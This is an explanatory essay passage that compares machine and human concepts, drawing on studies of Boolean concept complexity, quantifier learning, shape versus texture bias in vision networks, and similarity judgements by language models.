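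A shared inductive bias can also produce agreement between models of the same kind. Colour is easy to read even from untrained image networks, so two of them might group pictures by colour before either has learned anything about the objects in them. If colour stayed prominent during training, measures based on distances would score the networks as similar whatever features they used to classify the objects. So the high agreement among vision models is weak evidence that they have found natural concepts.

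This explanation works less well for a vision model and a language model. A bias towards colourful pixels and a bias towards common words would not by themselves give the two models matching neighbours. The pictures and captions have to share information, and both models have to represent it. Biases can still determine which shared information is prominent. If both models are biased towards broad distinctions, such as animals against buildings, they will agree on those and may miss equally real distinctions that are harder to learn.

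*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that correlations of this kind do not establish what a representation is about, and that researchers need to examine how the whole system uses it. Translation between embeddings partly addresses this objection, because a translated vector has to work in the other model's space. Intervening on the same concept in two models would provide stronger evidence. If their answers changed in the same way, the models would share a concept that they use as well as represent.

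Comparisons between scientific models depend less on human descriptions. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven separately developed models of atomic interactions organise the surroundings of atoms in similar ways and preserve periodic trends among the elements. Shared habits of writing or photography cannot explain this similarity. But the models may have learned from physicists' simulations that make the same approximations, which could partly explain their agreement.

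Natural latents suggest a way to separate the two explanations. Whether a variable satisfies mediation and redundancy depends only on the data, so in an artificial world a researcher could work out which variables qualify before training any networks. The researcher could then add variables that are equally easy to extract but appear in only one part of each input, and train networks of several designs. If the networks agreed on these variables as often as on the natural latents, ease of extraction would be enough to explain the agreement.

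## How machine concepts compare with human ones

People may find a concept strange even if many models share it. Psychologists study human concepts mostly through behaviour, such as how quickly people learn a category, which other things they apply a new word to, and which objects they call alike. Researchers have adapted these measures to test neural networks.

### Concepts that people find hard

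*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) tested whether people find a concept harder to learn when its definition is longer. Participants learned invented species of amoeba, whose nuclei differed in three or four features, such as size and shading, each with two possible values. For each species, participants saw a screen for 10 to 20 seconds that showed the members in one group and all the other amoebas in another. They then sorted the amoebas from memory.

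Feldman measured each concept's Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest formula that defines it with "and", "or" and "not". The length is the number of times the formula mentions a feature. Suppose a means that the nucleus is large, b that it is dark and c that it is round. Write ab for "a and b", a + b for "a or b", and a′ for "not a". These features allow eight kinds of amoeba, and listing the members of a species that contains four of them takes 12 mentions. For an easy species, the list shrinks to one mention:

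a′b′c′ + a′b′c + a′bc′ + a′bc = a′

The members are all the amoebas with small nuclei, so shade and shape don't matter. For a hard species, the list barely shrinks:

a′b′c′ + a′bc + ab′c + abc′ = a′(b′c′ + bc) + a(b′c + bc′)

Features appear ten times in this formula. An amoeba belongs if its nucleus has none or exactly two of the three features, so checking only two of them doesn't help determine whether it belongs.

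Across 41 types of concept, people's accuracy fell as the shortest formula for the concept grew longer. People also did better when fewer items fit the concept than didn't. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. The second factor may also explain an older finding that people learn "large and dark" more easily than "large or dark", although both formulas mention two features. Only one of the four combinations of size and shade fits "large and dark", while three fit "large or dark".

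In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on the experiment, Chater (2000) suggested that Boolean complexity measures how natural a concept is. More exactly, it measures simplicity, and the experiment shows that this kind of simplicity partly predicts what people learn easily. A concept's Boolean complexity also depends on which operations the language treats as basic. The hard species is a version of parity, which a language with "exclusive or" as a basic operation could define with three mentions of features. Its difficulty therefore reflects how people learn as well as its logical structure. Neural networks often struggle with parity too, so in this case their bias resembles the human one.

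### Training a network to prefer short formulas

A network can also acquire a human-like preference through training. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, started from Rational Rules, an existing model of how people learn concepts. It has a grammar that generates formulas at random, and longer formulas generally come up less often. The method has three steps:

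1. The researchers drew 10,000 concepts from the grammar, each of which sorted 16 objects with four yes-or-no features.
2. For each concept, they made a training set of up to 20 labelled examples, with an occasional wrong label, and a test set of all 16 objects.
3. They searched for starting weights from which a little training on any one of these concepts would give good results on its test set.

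The third step is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. With a single training step of size α, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

the sum over concepts i of L_i,test(θ − α∇L_i,train(θ)).

The expression in brackets gives the weights after one step of gradient descent on concept i. Here θ only has to be a good starting point, whereas ordinary training would reduce the error at θ itself.

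The researchers compared the result with a classic experiment in which people learned labels for nine of the 16 objects and then classified all of them. A rule based on the first feature alone classifies seven of the nine correctly, and a more complicated rule classifies all nine correctly. The network's answers explained 95 per cent of the variation in people's answers. For one of the other seven objects, people chose category A 82 per cent of the time, and the network gave that category a probability of 84 per cent. On the concepts that Feldman's work built on, a single-feature rule was also easiest for the network and the parity-like rule was hardest.

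A standard network explained none of the variation because it gave all 16 objects the same probability, 52 per cent. It had learned almost nothing from the training it received, so the comparison shows that the special starting weights made learning much faster, but not which rule an ordinary network would learn after enough training. The experiment also shows only that a network can acquire a human-like bias, not that networks have one to begin with. The same method should also be able to instil a preference for grue-like concepts if the grammar used them as basic terms.

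### Words such as "every" and "most"

Human languages give another indication of which concepts people favour. Quantifiers, words such as "every", "most" and "some", relate two groups of things, and linguists have found regularities in their meanings across languages. Three of these are:

- **Monotonicity.** Making one of the groups larger or smaller can change the truth of the sentence in only one direction. If more than three dogs bark loudly, for instance, more than three dogs bark.
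- **Quantity.** Only the numbers of things matter. A quantifier that meant "the first three" would break this rule, because it depends on order.
- **Conservativity.** Someone can check "every dog barks" by looking only at dogs. An invented quantifier that meant "there are as many dogs as barkers" would break this rule, because checking it means counting other animals that bark.

Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to judge whether sentences with quantifiers were true. The networks more easily learned meanings with the properties of monotonicity and quantity, so ease of learning explained these two properties well. But they learned conservative and non-conservative quantifiers equally well, and the researchers suggest that conservativity has some other source.

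Symmetry may explain the exception. "Not all dogs bark" is true if there is a dog that doesn't bark, and "not only dogs bark" is true if there is a barker that isn't a dog. Swapping the labels "dog" and "barker" turns one task into the other. A network that treats the two labels alike should therefore learn both tasks equally easily, even though only "not all" is conservative.

Children in one experiment learned new conservative quantifiers but not non-conservative ones. They may have acquired this preference from the language around them, since almost all the quantifiers they hear are conservative. Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik report in *Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals* that adults' learning also follows such regularities, but adults have had even more exposure to language. It is therefore hard to tell from either group whether the preference shaped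 languages or came from them.

### How children and networks learn to use shape

Children tend to extend a new name to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour or material. This shape bias can come from experience. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) describes a study in which 17-month-old children learned four new names over seven weekly play sessions. Objects with the same name had the same shape but differed in colour and material. By the end, the children extended even unfamiliar names by shape, while children who had missed the sessions did not.

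Feinman and Lake gave small networks similar training. One network received each object as 60 binary digits, 20 each for shape, colour and texture. They tested it with an object whose shape, colour and texture were all new, and three others that each matched the first in one of these respects. They took the network's choice to be whichever of the three produced internal activations most similar to those for the first object. Before training, it chose the shape match 35 per cent of the time, close to the one-third expected by chance. After training on three examples in each of four categories, it did so 80 per cent of the time. A network that received images needed more data, reaching 75 per cent with six examples in each of eight categories.

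When the categories were based on colour rather than shape, networks learned a colour bias, and they needed less data than they did to learn a shape bias. A trained network's shape bias may therefore reflect how people name things rather than a bias inherent in the network.

### The dispute over texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared people with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, and ResNet-50, one of the networks, gave it 22.1 per cent of the time.

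The training data partly explained this. Networks that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right ImageNet label among their top five guesses 70 per cent of the time, so the task hardly required overall shape. The researchers then gave every training photograph the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. The same patch-based design scored only 10 per cent on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81 per cent of the answers that matched either shape or texture.

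Later researchers have criticised the test. The conflicting texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage over shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on stylised images did. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the score doesn't show how often a network recognises either shape or texture. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. When ImageNet networks could choose from all their usual labels, they recognised the shape in only 4 per cent of the conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent.

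Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces, smoothed away fine texture, or removed the colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
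|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older network relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than on texture. The smoothing result supports this only weakly, because by their own measures the filter left about half of the texture. The 6 × 6 grid is stronger evidence, because the network lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy even though the texture within each piece was kept. The artificial edges between pieces may have contributed to that loss. The findings of both experiments could be correct, since a network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict but still need local shape to recognise ordinary photographs.

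### Where newer vision models stand

Kim and colleagues built a test with ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as brain coral. Each image shows only one kind of cue. If the correct label is a network's r-th guess, the image scores 1/r, and a network's sensitivity to shape or texture is its average score on those images. Shape preference is then

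shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity).

By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no preference between shape and texture. Versions of OpenCLIP, which also learned from images and captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone, both preferred shape. However, the test now compares how well a network recognises the shapes of some things and the textures of others, instead of making the two cues compete. The result therefore depends on the categories the researchers chose.

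The order and quality of training images can also change the bias. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that imitated the development of human sight from birth to age 25. The images were blurred, pale and low in contrast at first, and gradually became clearer. On the conflict test, 90 per cent of one version's matching answers followed shape, compared with 34 per cent for a network trained only on clear images. A milder version reached 70 per cent and was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs. Poor early contrast mattered more than blur, and the effect weakened when the researchers shuffled the stages.

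Lu and colleagues also used scenes whose parts together formed a larger abstract shape. Their most shape-biased network identified the shape in 36 per cent of these images, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o and 21 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models have since had several successors, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. A network trained on stylised images identified the shape in only 14 per cent, despite its high shape score on the conflict test. A network can therefore prefer shape in that test without being good at combining scattered parts.

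### Which objects seem alike

In another test of human-like concepts, people see pictures of three objects, such as a dog, a wolf and a spoon, and choose the odd one out. In *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these choices from the activations of LLaMA3-70B, a language model trained only on text. They gave the model descriptions of objects, recorded its activations just before it produced each object's name, and used these to measure how similar the objects were. For each group of three, the predicted odd one out was the object that didn't belong to the most similar pair.

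This method predicted 63.2 per cent of people's choices. Guessing would get a third right. People often disagree, so the researchers estimated that no method could exceed about 67.7 per cent. The method covered 87 per cent of the distance between guessing and that limit. Older word representations, based on which words occur together, predicted 48.1 per cent of choices.

The close match is striking because the people judged pictures and the model had only text. But many of these choices probably depend on broad groups such as animals and food, which vision models and language models also tend to agree on. Agreement on a dog, a wolf and a spoon is weak evidence that the model and people would divide up dogs in the same way.

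### More abstract tasks

*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 pretrained networks with macaques, children, adults in the United States and Tsimane people, an Indigenous group in Bolivia. All of them had to pick the option that matched a sample. The tasks involved, from least to most abstract, visual and semantic similarity, regularity of shape, and relations between things. The more abstract the task, the more the choices of both networks and macaques differed from those of adults.

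Li and colleagues also found that the networks' representations shared structure with those of all the human groups, and they suggest that networks and people may use overlapping strategies. Their evidence comes from representational similarity analysis, which prominent features can dominate. It is therefore weak evidence of a shared strategy, especially where the networks and people make different choices.

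The comparison with monkeys is also less settled than it seemed. In earlier experiments, people of all ages and levels of schooling found it easier to spot an odd shape among regular figures such as squares than among irregular ones. Baboons did not, and image networks behaved like the baboons. But Carnegie Mellon University reports a newer study in which monkeys, children and adults seemed to have the same basic intuitions about geometry. If that is right, a network's failure on shape regularity does not simply mean that it resembles a monkey.

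### Learning the same new facts

People and language models usually learn from very different material, which makes it hard to compare how they generalise. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, gave both the same invented facts about how five famous Americans, including Einstein and Elvis Presley, ranked at chess. Learners practised on eight true-or-false sentences about neighbours in the ranking, with each pair always named in the same order. The test had 40 sentences, including reversed versions and comparisons between people further apart in the ranking.

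People averaged 86 to 90 per cent on the test, depending on whether the ranking put Einstein above Presley. Three open language models, fine-tuned on the eight sentences, got 73 to 79 per cent. The models answered the practised sentences perfectly but did no better than guessing on the reversed ones. They did better when the researchers put the practice sentences in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, but still not as well as people. The models also relied more on prior expectations, such as that Einstein would be better at chess than Presley.

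More than half of the participants included in the analysis said they had kept the whole ranking in mind while learning. A ranking of five names is enough to answer all 40 questions, whereas eight separate answers cover only eight. When the prompt included a ranking, the models could match the people who had used one, so they could use a ranking but did not usually form one on their own.

The human average is somewhat inflated, because Han and McClelland excluded the quarter of participants who had not learned the practice sentences well enough. The models were also from 2024. Still, fine-tuning failed here to produce inferences that most people found easy, whereas in emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task changed behaviour far more widely than most people would expect.

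### A shared world or human-made data?

A learner without language can pick up some human categories. Researchers trained monkeys on about 100 pictures for each task and tested them on new ones. The monkeys learned to separate mammals from other animals, and natural things from artificial ones. They failed to separate Western objects from Eastern ones, or things related to fire from things related to water. Image networks trained without language predicted the monkeys' behaviour better than networks trained with language did, while the reverse was true for people's behaviour. It therefore seems that visible structure is enough for learning some human-like categories, while others depend on what people know and say about things.

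CLIP's results are consistent with this, because it learned from captions that people wrote and, of the models in Burgert and colleagues' experiments, it matched people most closely. But CLIP also differed from the other models in its training images and the amount of data, so the captions may be only part of the reason.

Networks can develop a shape bias without labels, and Lu and colleagues found that their visual diet strengthened the bias in these networks too. But people still took and selected the photographs, which usually show whole objects from familiar angles. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial photographs relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour. Fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns from above, so relying on texture there may follow the structure of the world better than a human-like preference for shape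 would.

The language model that Xu and colleagues studied placed human body parts closer to man-made objects than it placed other animals. People's judgements show a similar pattern, although a hand has more in common biologically with a paw than with a hammer. The model could have learned this from how people write about hands, but hands and hammers also occur together in the world people have made.
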